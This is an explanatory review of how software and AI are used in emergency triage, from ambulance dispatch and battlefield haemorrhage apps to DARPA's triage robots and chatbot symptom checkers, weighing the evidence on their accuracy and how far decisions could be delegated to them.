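Yet across all 169,049 calls that it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. In the group that saw warnings, its alerts came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest.

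Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers didn't comply with the alerts. The dispatchers may have had good reason not to, since more than four in five alerts were false, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool didn't explain any of them.

The design also left little room for improvement. Only calls that triggered the software entered the trial, and dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of those arrests unaided. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, which would have required almost perfect recognition, so it could have missed a real gain of four or five points.

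If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Letting the software send those ambulances itself seems worthwhile in a city with ambulances to spare, since it would have raised the number of such dispatches by only 2.7%. But someone would still have to tell the caller to start chest compressions.

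Later studies have confirmed that the software can detect cardiac arrests, but they haven't shown that patients benefit. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Byrsell's team in which software recognised 86% of arrests, typically after 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. A 2023 analysis by Blomberg's team found that the arrests the software missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. Human call-takers would struggle with the same calls, so they and the software may not be very good at catching each other's errors.

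The review found no second randomised trial of cardiac-arrest alerts. Eleven of its 18 studies developed new models, and none of those reported external validation or calibration. Comparisons with people were mixed. One model assigned urgency correctly in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists, but it undertriaged more patients (8.1% against 6.7%).

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

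Sometimes two or more patients need an ambulance and only one is free. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could help dispatchers choose between the patients. The trial ran from 2021 to 2024 in two Swedish regions with about half a million people and 32 ambulances at the busiest hours.

A nurse had already spoken to each patient or caller and decided that the patient needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button. In half of cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score. The dispatcher consulted the nurses and could send the ambulance to a different patient.

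The score came from a model trained on past calls, which used the patient's age and sex, the answers to the nurse's questions and the text of the nurse's notes. It predicted four things, including abnormal findings when the crew arrived and hospital admission or death. The researchers judged the choices by a different measure, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which summarises how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. They counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the highest NEWS, or to one who tied for it.

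| How the patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the score | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with the score | 68.3% |
| By always following the score (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

The score almost doubled the dispatchers' small advantage over random choice. Dispatchers also decided faster, typically sending the ambulance 96 seconds after selecting the patients, compared with 202 seconds without the score.

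The result is fragile. The trial included 1,245 of these decisions instead of the planned 1,500, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that a different random seed for filling in missing vital signs could make the main result statistically insignificant. The group with the score had more cases than the group without it, perhaps because dispatchers tried again when the screen showed no recommendation. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. The trial also measured which patients were sicker when the crew arrived, so it does not show that anyone lived longer.

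The last row of the table matters most for autonomy. Dispatchers followed the score 80.9% of the time, and when they departed from it, they made worse choices on average. With TriageGO, the nurses who usually agreed with the software did better than it would have done alone. But NEWS may be an unfair measure of the Swedish dispatchers' choices. An old woman lying on the floor with a broken hip can have normal vital signs, so a dispatcher who sent her an ambulance before a patient with a fever would be counted as wrong.

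The screen also showed the model's confidence. High-confidence recommendations were right 78.5% of the time and low-confidence ones 67.4%, yet dispatchers followed both about equally often. If dispatchers had followed every high-confidence recommendation and kept their own choices for the rest, they would have been right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as if they had always followed the model.

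Ambulance dispatch is one of the more plausible places to try autonomous triage. A nurse has already assessed every patient, the software only decides the order in which they are sent help, and the dispatch centres normally keep an ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls. A wrong choice could still be serious, because half of the patients in the trial waited at least 45 minutes to be assigned a vehicle.

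Language models have had an easier test, with no real patients waiting. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o Mini chose between ambulance requests in written scenarios. It agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous.

### Tools on board the ambulance

Once a crew reaches the patient, software can use measurements instead of a caller's description. The US Army's APPRAISE-HRI is an Android app that estimates the risk that an injured person is bleeding dangerously, rating it low, average or high. It takes heart rate and blood pressure from a portable monitor and updates its estimate every minute. The US Army Medical Research and Development Command calls it the first triage system that the FDA has cleared for assessing the risk of haemorrhage in trauma patients.

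The FDA cleared it in April 2024 as a class II device, for military medics to use on American service members. According to the clearance documents, which Innolitics reproduces, the app is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment". The medic decides whom to evacuate first, and the app can help with that decision.

The Army tested the app on vital signs recorded from 5,895 adult trauma patients on the way to hospital or in an emergency department. The table uses the app's first estimate for each patient.

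| Risk level | Patients with haemorrhage | Other patients | Share with haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 25 | 1,347 | 1.8% |
| II (average) | 257 | 3,631 | 6.6% |
| III (high) | 261 | 374 | 41.1% |

The Army's main measure was the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a result is in patients with and without the condition. Of the bleeding patients, 48.1% had a level III reading, compared with 7.0% of the others, a ratio of 6.9. A level III reading is therefore a strong reason to hurry. Its absence is much less informative, because a medic who evacuated only level III patients would leave behind 282 of the 543 bleeding patients.

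The app performed consistently across most groups, but its ability to identify bleeding was less certain in patients with penetrating injuries, mainly because the test included few of them. This matters because the app is meant for soldiers, who are often hurt by bullets and shrapnel. The test also didn't measure whether medics make better decisions with the app than without it.

Other trauma models are further from use. Bignami and colleagues describe one, trained on 2,809 trauma patients, that uses continuous monitor readings to predict up to 15 minutes ahead whether a patient will need a life-saving intervention. They also cite a review of 25 models for predicting haemorrhage and transfusion, in which several types reached AUCs above 0.9 but most studies had no external validation.

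An ECG suits software better than a phone call does, because the machine records the heart's signal directly. If the software alerted the catheterization team itself, it would save the time the crew or a doctor spends confirming its reading. But a false alarm would bring in the team unnecessarily and might take the patient past a nearer hospital. If the software missed a heart attack, emergency department staff could usually still catch it by repeating the ECG. None of the studies described here tested whether newer AI is accurate enough to skip human confirmation. Even a perfect alert would help only the minority of heart attack patients who come by ambulance.

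### Voice agents that answer without a person

Voice agents now take some of the calls that American call centres receive on their non-emergency lines, such as those about noise, lost property or a towed car. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes one called Matthew that handles administrative lines in Charleston County, South Carolina. A similar agent from the start-up Aurelian was in use in more than a dozen US cities, according to TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers*.

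These agents perform a form of triage because they decide whether a caller needs to speak to a person, though they don't assign an acuity level. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, a document on the US government's 911 website, describes one such system. Staff spent about 30 days collecting the reasons people called the non-emergency line, then wrote a response for each common one. The software compares the caller's words with a list of phrases. If it finds a match, it offers to text the caller a link to the information, and the call ends if the caller accepts.

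Callers can opt out of the software at several points, but they then join the non-emergency queue. Someone who mistakenly calls the non-emergency number about a stroke could therefore opt out and still wait behind callers with routine questions.

Newer agents are supposed to recognise an emergency and transfer the caller at once. Prepared's *How AI voice assistants help 911 centers triage non emergency calls* describes a caller who, halfway through a routine report, mentioned sparks and people walking towards them. The agent stopped its questions and passed the call to emergency dispatch. Each call centre can write its own rules for such transfers, for instance if a caller reporting a lost dog then mentions a bite. Prepared sells this software, and one successful transfer does not show how many emergencies the agent misses.

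New Orleans has gone further by using an agent on its emergency line. The city had already put AI on its 311 information line in April 2026, according to Orleans Parish Communication District's *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers* (2026). When many people call 911 about the same event, such as a large fire, the agent asks each caller whether they are calling about it. Callers who say yes can get information or updates, and the rest go to a human. The district says in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026) that AI will not handle emergency calls.

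The question sorts callers by what they are calling about, not by how urgently they need help. A woman trapped on the third floor of the burning building would truthfully answer yes. What the agent did when she said she was trapped would determine whether she reached a person. Without the agent, though, she might wait in a queue behind fifty people reporting smoke.

A brief search found no study that counts the emergencies these agents miss, though one may exist. A call centre could start by checking whether callers rang 911 within a day of the agent closing their call. If one non-emergency call in 500 concealed a real emergency, the centre would need at least 150,000 calls to show that the agent missed fewer than 1% of those emergencies, even if the agent missed none in the sample.

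## Could machines sort casualties when there are too few medics?

In exercises, robots and drones can already find casualties and suggest whom to treat first. No published test described here compares medics who have robots with medics who don't, so it is unknown whether the machines save lives. Even so, the case for autonomy is stronger at a disaster scene than in a hospital, because without a machine some casualties at the scene may not be assessed.

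A mass-casualty incident has more casualties than the responders present can treat at once. An emergency department expects to treat everyone eventually, so triage there sets the order of treatment. After a bombing or a train crash, some people will die before their turn comes, and responders may have to leave others untreated on purpose.

### Sorting by colour

The best-known method is START (simple triage and rapid treatment), which a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, devised in the 1980s. The responder first tells everyone who can walk to go to a meeting point. These people are green, meaning that their injuries are probably minor. The responder then goes to each person still on the ground and makes up to four checks:

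- If the person isn't breathing, the responder opens the airway. Someone who starts to breathe is red (immediate), and someone who doesn't is black (dead).
- Anyone who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is red.
- Anyone with no pulse at the wrist is red.
- Anyone who can't follow a simple command is red.

Everyone else is yellow, which means that treatment can be delayed. The checks take less than a minute per person.

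SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment/transport) is a newer method that an American expert group proposed in 2008 as a national standard. The responder asks people to walk, then asks the rest to wave, and goes first to those who do neither or who have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding. She gives the quickest treatments, such as a tourniquet, before assigning a colour.

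SALT also has a grey category, "expectant", for people who are alive but unlikely to survive with the resources available. START has no equivalent. The label depends on the scene as well as the injury. A man with burns over most of his body might be tagged red if he is one of three casualties and grey if he is one of two hundred. If more ambulances arrive, his tag can change from grey to red.

### How accurate are human responders?

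*METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of START and found that responders gave about 73% of casualties the right category. They rated about 14% too urgent and 10% not urgent enough. Many of the studies used simulated patients.

Results from a real disaster were worse. In *Does START Triage Work?* (2009), Kahn, Schultz and colleagues compared the triage colours given to 148 people after a 2002 train crash in California with what their hospital records later showed. Responders had chosen the right colour for 66 people, one that was too urgent for 79, and one that was not urgent enough for three. Only two of the 22 people they had marked red belonged in that category.

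Overtriage on that scale could be deadly if it keeps surgeons busy with patients who could wait. The main evidence is *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (2002), a review by the trauma surgeon Eric Frykberg. For ten bombings, he plotted the share of urgent-rated casualties who were not critically injured against the share of critically injured survivors who later died. The two rose together, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

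Ten points on a graph can't show that overtriage caused the deaths. A larger and more chaotic bombing may make both triage and care worse. The London bombings of July 2005 did not fit the pattern. Aylwin, König and colleagues (2006) report in *Reduction in critical mortality in urban mass casualty incidents* that responders gave 55 people priority although only 20 were critically injured, an overtriage rate of 64%, yet only three of the 20 died. London had several large hospitals to share the casualties. Overtriage is probably most dangerous where all the casualties go to one hospital, or where two medics have to treat everyone.

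### When nobody can reach the casualties

Kimberly Elenberg, who works on rescue robots at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the basic argument for machines in eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*: "We simply do not have enough responders for mass-casualty incidents." Two medics spending one minute on each casualty would need 50 minutes to triage 100 people without treating any of them, and someone with a severed artery may bleed to death in five minutes.

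Some scenes are too dangerous for medics to enter. Jody Cantu of the US Air Force Research Laboratory told Tucker (2026) that her team wants robots for scenes where troops may have been exposed to dangerous chemicals, so that medics don't become casualties too.

A machine doesn't have to be very accurate to help in these conditions. Suppose 20 of 100 casualties are bleeding to death, 50 of the others can walk, and the medics can reach only 20 people in time. The table shows how many of the bleeding casualties they would reach on average with each method of choosing. A "60% detector" flags 60% of bleeding casualties and wrongly flags 40% of the rest. For an "80% detector", the figures are 80% and 20%.

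| How the medics choose 20 people | Bleeding casualties reached |
|---|---|
| At random | 4 |
| From those flagged by a 60% detector | 5.5 |
| From those flagged by an 80% detector | 10 |
| After telling everyone who can walk to leave | 8 |
| After telling walkers to leave, with a 60% detector | 10 |
| After telling walkers to leave, with an 80% detector | 14.5 |

A medic who shouts to casualties does better than the poor detector and nearly as well as the good one. Even the poor detector beats random choice, but that comparison makes the machine look more useful than it is. The machine should be judged by comparing medics using their usual methods with the same medics using its help. Its advantage is much larger where no medic can get close enough to shout.

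### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The largest test of these machines was a competition that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from November 2023 to November 2026. Teams sent drones and ground robots into mock disasters, where actors and manikins played the casualties. The machines had to find the casualties and report on their condition without touching them.

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, from the University of Pennsylvania's team, PRONTO. A drone flies over the scene and marks each person it detects. The software normally treats two detections less than two metres apart as the same person, so it could count two casualties lying side by side as one.

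Wheeled robots then drive to each mark. A robot can estimate a heart rate from about ten seconds of video, because skin changes colour slightly with each pulse. It can also play instructions through a speaker and record the answers, while a model checks the images for wounds. The results go to a map on the responders' phones or tablets.

In the 2025 event, the machines had to operate fully autonomously. For each casualty, DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists five points for the right location, four each for correctly reporting whether the person had severe bleeding or trouble breathing, and fewer for wounds, alertness and vital signs. Teams could also earn bonuses for speed.

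Teams lost two points if their machine missed a severe bleed or reported one that wasn't there, even though a missed bleed can kill within minutes. A team that answered by tossing a coin would have gained an average of one point per casualty.

DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, came first with 728 points over the two runs, followed by the University of Maryland's RoboScout with 630 and Coordinated Robotics with 546. The lowest total was 0. DART scored 536 points in one run and only 192 in the other, so even the best system was inconsistent. The teams' accuracy can't be worked out from these totals, because DARPA does not list the number of casualties or the highest possible score beside them.

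A separate contest used data from real trauma patients instead of actors. Software had to predict which life-saving treatments each patient would soon receive. In the 2025 results, published in DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data*, the best team scored 25.9 with detailed health records and 25.5 with vital signs alone. The similar scores are encouraging because medics at a disaster scene won't have the records. But the software predicted what doctors did, which may differ from what patients needed.

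### What one team's robots got right

Few teams have published detailed results. Team Chiron, from Carnegie Mellon, did so for the first event, in 2024, where it came fourth of 11. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for 20 casualties in two runs, and leaves out a third because the hardware failed.

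Chiron's robots had a separate program for each of nine findings, such as severe bleeding, a head wound or closed eyes. These programs often gave no answer because a sensor had failed or something blocked the view. The team therefore added a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely each finding is given the others. Three emergency medicine experts helped set the probabilities. They said, for example, that losing part of a leg almost always causes severe bleeding, which the team translated into a probability of 80% to 95%. If a camera detects the missing limb but the blood detector gives no answer, the network can still infer that the person is probably bleeding.

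*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) compares the robots' reports with and without the network.

| | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported, of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Findings correct, of 180 | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |
| Correct on severe bleeding, of 20 casualties | 6 | 12 |

Most of the improvement came from the robots answering more often. Their answers were correct a little under half the time without the network and 56% of the time with it.

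The result for severe bleeding is the most important and the least impressive. There are only two possible answers, so tossing a coin for each of the 20 casualties would get at least 12 right about one time in four. The published figures therefore do not show that Chiron's robots could reliably recognise the injury that most needs a fast response. This was the team's first event, and newer systems may do much better.

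### From findings to lives

Rusiecki and colleagues call the 53% "triage accuracy", but it measures how many individual findings were correct, not how well casualties were prioritised. Suppose the robots report eight of nine findings correctly for a man with a groin wound but miss the bleeding. Their report is 89% accurate, yet a medic who relies on it may leave him until last. If the robots get only three findings right for another casualty, but one of those is severe bleeding, that casualty is treated first.

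Ranking a casualty correctly doesn't guarantee that he survives. A medic still has to reach him in time, stop the bleeding and get him to a surgeon. The robot's ranking also makes no difference if the medic would have gone to him first anyway because he was screaming or lying in a pool of blood.

Mock casualties also make some injuries easier to recognise than they would be in practice. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) define severe bleeding by signs a camera can see, such as squirting or pooling blood, or blood on at least four parts of the body. Someone bleeding into the abdomen may have no visible blood. Actors can gasp and lie still, but they can't simulate low blood pressure.

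### The 2026 final

DARPA designed the final to measure something closer to lives saved. It took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas, and had two parts.

The first part tested four skills separately: finding casualties, rapid triage, detailed assessment and vital signs. In rapid triage, the machines had five minutes to put each casualty into one of five groups. The two urgent groups were for life-threatening bleeding and breathing problems, the two non-urgent groups were for people who could walk and people who couldn't, and the fifth was for the dead.

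The rapid triage score gave more points for earlier answers, and each wrong answer deducted half the points a right one earned. A team that classified 20 casualties halfway through the five minutes and got 12 right would score about 20 out of 100, despite having an accuracy of 60%, the minimum required to win the prize for this test.

The best four teams could qualify for the second part, in which medics worked with the robots. The robots searched for ten minutes before the medics entered. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury had a fixed time of death and counted as treated if a medic arrived early enough. The table gives the scoring weights.

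| What the score measured | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time | 20% |
| Machines finding casualties quickly and accurately | 25% |
| Machines triaging casualties quickly and accurately | 25% |
| Correct priorities for evacuation | 15% |
| Correct choices for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

Teams got another 15 points if their machines navigated without remote control for at least 60% of the run. A team earned only ten more points if its medics reached all of the severely injured casualties rather than half, so a team whose medics reached half could beat one whose medics reached all of them.

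The rules barred people from confirming or correcting the machines' triage categories before the team submitted them. The software therefore assessed casualties autonomously, but medics still chose where to go. By the definitions used for hospital triage, the system recommended priorities and a person made the decision.

RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize after coming third in 2024 and second in 2025. Herschbach (2026) reports that it overtook DART. RoboScout's drones and robot dogs carry cameras, radar and microphones. Coloured pins on the medics' tablets show where the casualties are and how urgently each needs help.

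Tucker describes an earlier demonstration of this, a mock 13-vehicle pile-up in Virginia with about two dozen casualties. Two drones and three robot dogs searched for ten minutes. One dog told a casualty, "Move your arms so I can check if you're mobile." James Martin, a medic with 19 years' experience, watched the pins appear and divided the urgent casualties between himself and his partner before they ran in. He called the live pictures "game-changing". The second casualty he treated was a manikin with a groin wound, which he said would not have survived without immediate care.

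Martin's opinion is useful, but he didn't run the course without the tablet, so nobody knows when he would otherwise have found the manikin. DARPA's rules for the final also describe no run in which medics worked alone, though its director, Stephen Winchell, said afterward that the agency had "decisively proven" the value of human-machine teams. Ten days after the awards, DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* still listed no scores for the final. The prize shows that RoboScout was better than the other machines, but it doesn't show whether its medics did better than medics without machines.

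The rules also favour the robots in two ways. First, no casualty deteriorated during the ten minutes before the medics entered, so the robots' search did no harm. In a real incident, that head start would delay care unless the robots arrived before the medics. Second, each team could have up to six people running as many as ten machines. If those six have to travel to the scene anyway, some of them could carry tourniquets instead. This objection would weaken if one person could run the system from a safe distance.

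### Tests with soldiers

The US Army has tried a different approach, in which medics put sensors on casualties after reaching them. In May 2026 the 68th Theater Medical Command held the Autonomous Triage and Treatment Challenge in Poland, where medics tried several sensors with predictive AI on simulated casualties. Despite the event's name, the devices only advised the medics. The organisers mainly wanted to learn whether soldiers found the devices useful and would trust them in the field. EIN Presswire's *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge in* (2026) gives no accuracy figures.

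ATRACT, a British research project, combines drone video with sensors worn by soldiers and leaves the decision to a person. Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, report 85.7% accuracy, but the task was to tell apart six scripted actions by healthy cadets, who pretended to have an arm or head injury, limped, collapsed, crawled or ran. Because the cadets' vital signs were normal, the researchers altered some of them to resemble those of intensive care patients, using "bleeding" as the model for an arm injury. The result shows that the software can recognise acted injuries, but it is little evidence that the software can tell which of two wounded soldiers will die first.

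### Which decisions could a machine make?

Finding casualties is the safest task to delegate to a machine. If a robot mistakes a pile of clothes for a person, a medic takes a short walk for nothing. If it misses someone, that person is no worse off than without the robot, as long as medics don't assume that unmarked areas of the map have no casualties.

Ranking casualties carries more risk, but medics can correct a bad ranking when they arrive. False alarms do more harm when there are few medics, because a map with 40 red pins would give two medics little help in deciding whom to treat first. The threshold for a red pin should therefore be higher when medics are scarce.

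Evacuation decisions are harder to correct. In the final, the machines had to choose who got the first 4 to 12 places on the vehicles, and once a real vehicle has left, that choice is nearly irreversible. But a medic usually has time to check the choice first, because someone has to load the casualties anyway.

A black pin, which marks a casualty as dead, may be the most dangerous one on the map, because a medic in a hurry will not visit that person and the label can take effect without anyone approving it. In START, a responder marks someone black only after opening the airway and seeing that breathing doesn't start. DARPA's robots couldn't do that because the rules forbade them to touch anyone. They had to rely on detecting no vital signs and no response, which can also happen when a sensor fails or when a deaf or unconscious person is lying under a blanket. A safer map would mark such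 people as "no signs of life detected" and keep them on the list for a medic to check.

To label a living person expectant, a machine would need to predict survival, account for the help on its way and estimate how many other people could be saved with the same effort. Its mistakes would also be hard to discover. If software labels a woman expectant and medics leave her, she will probably die, and her death will make the label look correct even if treatment would have saved her.

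The DARPA Triage Challenge didn't test whether a system could decide which casualties to give up on. The final had no "expectant" category for casualties who are unlikely to survive. An unresponsive casualty with signs of life got the highest evacuation priority, whatever the chance of survival.

Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, has studied such choices since 2022. Experienced medics disagree about them, so there may be no correct answer to train software on. The programme's researchers therefore try to measure how a trusted person makes decisions and build software that decides in a similar way. They then test whether people would be more willing to delegate to software that reflects their own priorities.

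*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used 62 triage scenarios to test whether prompts could steer language models towards particular attitudes, including fairness and moral desert, the idea that a person's past conduct affects what they deserve. A medic who cares about moral desert might treat a bystander before the man who planted the bomb, even if the bomber was more badly hurt.

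A medic could be more willing to rely on software that matches her values, but those values could still be wrong. The casualties never chose her and might prefer another medic's priorities. Someone with public authority would have to decide in advance which values the software should follow, as health services already do when they adopt a triage protocol.

Until then, a machine should not withhold care from a living person whom a medic could reach. Rusiecki and colleagues, who built one of these systems, also want robots to help human experts rather than replace them. If no medic can reach the scene, labelling someone expectant does not deprive them of care, because none is available. The robots can keep watching everyone and update the ranking, so that the first medic to arrive can use it to decide whom to treat first.

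## Where does medicine already let software decide alone?

Medicine lets software make a few narrow decisions alone, such as whether to shock a patient's heart or whether someone with diabetes needs an eye specialist. Chatbots and symptom checkers tell people how urgently they need care, and at least one English general practice has let software book appointments by urgency. The approved devices each answer a limited question with a fairly safe fallback, which emergency triage usually doesn't have.

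### When the patient is the only check

When a woman asks a chatbot about her wheezing, no nurse sees the answer. If the answer is to wait until tomorrow, only she can overrule it, even though she asked because she didn't know what to do.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool within days of its launch in January. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, covering 30 scenarios with and without test results. Each description had 16 versions, which varied details such as race and whether relatives played down the symptoms, giving 960 answers in total. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

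The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in February, became known for its finding that the tool undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers also tested four more obvious emergencies but left them out of the figure.

| Emergency | Answers | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
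| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Across all six emergencies, the tool undertriaged 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

The asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, a raised carbon dioxide level suggested that the patient's breathing was starting to fail. The tool often identified the danger. In one answer, it described the situation as "unstable" but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences.

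When the patient could safely stay at home, the tool also recommended a doctor's appointment in 64.8% of its answers.

Its suicide warnings were erratic. In one scenario, a patient had thought of a method of suicide, and a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 versions. When the researchers added vital signs and laboratory results to the same scenario, the banner never appeared. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in a Mount Sinai news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk".

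### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because people don't normally use ChatGPT the way the study did. The researchers had told ChatGPT to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first. They argued that it was unlikely to do better with the incomplete information patients provide.

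*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered by giving the same 60 cases to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. The table shows the models' results on the four descriptions behind the 51.6% figure.

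| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter for one of four levels | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A letter for one of four levels | 20.8% |

In the models' free-text answers to the rewritten cases, every "miss" was advice to get seen the same day. The scale has no level between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so the language models acting as judges chose the later one. Scored this way, the free-text answers looked three times as dangerous as the models' answers in the original format.

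About 60% of all free-text answers to the rewritten cases also depended on something the patient had yet to check. A model might tell someone with diabetes to test for ketones and go to hospital if the result was high. That could be sensible advice, but a single letter can't express it, and the test ended before the patient could reply.

The answer format can also make models look worse in the opposite way. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only four of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option.

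The retest is a good reason to distrust the 51.6% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The models gave new answers in each format, so the researchers couldn't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. None of the formats let a model ask a question and use the reply.

The tool has also changed since the study, whose log recorded a version of GPT-5 mini. In July, OpenAI began offering the health features to American adults, using GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for subscribers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay*. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant misses fewer warning signs than older models and physicians do, but Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* notes that nobody outside the company has verified its results. Nick Tiller,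 who studies chatbots' health advice, said in WTOP News' *ChatGPT Health wants to help inform you about your health* (2026) that he had not yet seen an audit of the current models.

### Why published miss rates differ so much

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate of undertriage in psychiatric emergencies. It tested 15 chatbots on 112 invented cases, a quarter of them emergencies. The chatbots undertriaged in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5%, with a plausible range of 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They often identified that the person was getting much worse but treated the lack of an active plan for suicide or violence as reassuring.

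This test was easier in some ways. The messages typically ran to more than 500 words, and each contained every fact needed to choose the right level, which is more than a frightened person is likely to write. The instructions also told the chatbot that its task was psychiatric triage.

The chatbots missed few emergencies partly because they rated many other people as urgent. Of their 786 errors, 763 were overtriage, meaning they rated a case as more urgent than it was. When a patient needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 19.6% of the time. A service that followed their advice would catch most emergencies but need many more urgent appointments.

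Studies with real patients are rarer. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four that met its criteria, and all four tested tools that used fixed rules instead of machine learning. Reported undertriage rates ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies did not measure the same thing.

The 17.2% comes from Omaolo, a Finnish symptom checker, and includes every patient the tool rated less urgent than a nurse did. The 2% comes from a Canadian tool whose researchers counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. Omaolo's rate falls to 2.4%, about the same as the Canadian tool's, when its researchers count only patients whom a nurse considered urgent but the tool sent to non-urgent care or told to look after themselves.

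The choice of denominator can matter just as much.

| Test | Published undertriage rate | Same data, counted differently |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 51.6% of emergencies | 9.0% of all cases with a single correct level |
| 15 chatbots on psychiatric cases | 5.5% of emergencies | 1.4% of all cases |
| Omaolo | 17.2% of all patients | 2.4% of all patients, counting only unsafe advice |

The rate also depends on the choice of cases. A chatbot will look safe on a test full of strokes and severe allergic reactions but dangerous on one with early asthma attacks. Doctors may disagree about the right answer. The clinician who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought same-day care was appropriate in some of the cases scored as misses. In the psychiatric test, two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63.1% of the time.

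These rates therefore can't be used to rank the tools. A fair comparison would give each tool the same patients, let it ask them questions, and track their outcomes. None of the four primary-care studies measured harm directly or checked whether the tool was less accurate for some social groups than others.

### From symptom checker to appointment book

NHS 111 online, England's public symptom checker, also relies on fixed rules. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared it with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten invented cases, five of them emergencies. NHS 111 online recognised four of the five. It advised the fifth patient, who had a sudden dangerous rise in eye pressure, to speak to a nurse by phone instead of going straight to hospital. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, but they also sent a patient with a kidney infection to the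 emergency department, which Brown judged unnecessary.

The chatbots' perfect score is weak evidence. After five emergencies without a miss, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. Brown also wrote and classified all ten cases alone.

The NHS is adding AI triage to its main app. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that the tool will direct patients to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department and should reach 200,000 people in its first year, and that health leaders have questioned the evidence. Clinicians will review all of its advice during the trial and can override it, according to UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients*. The government plans a full national launch by April 2028. The tool will remain decision support only if clinicians keep reviewing its advice after the trial.

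Smart Triage, made by the British company Rapid Health, already performs autonomous triage, although not in an emergency department. The software asks patients about their symptoms, judges how urgent they are and books an appointment without staff involvement. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, which promotes new health technology, calls it the UK's "only fully autonomous" system for triage and appointment scheduling in general practice.

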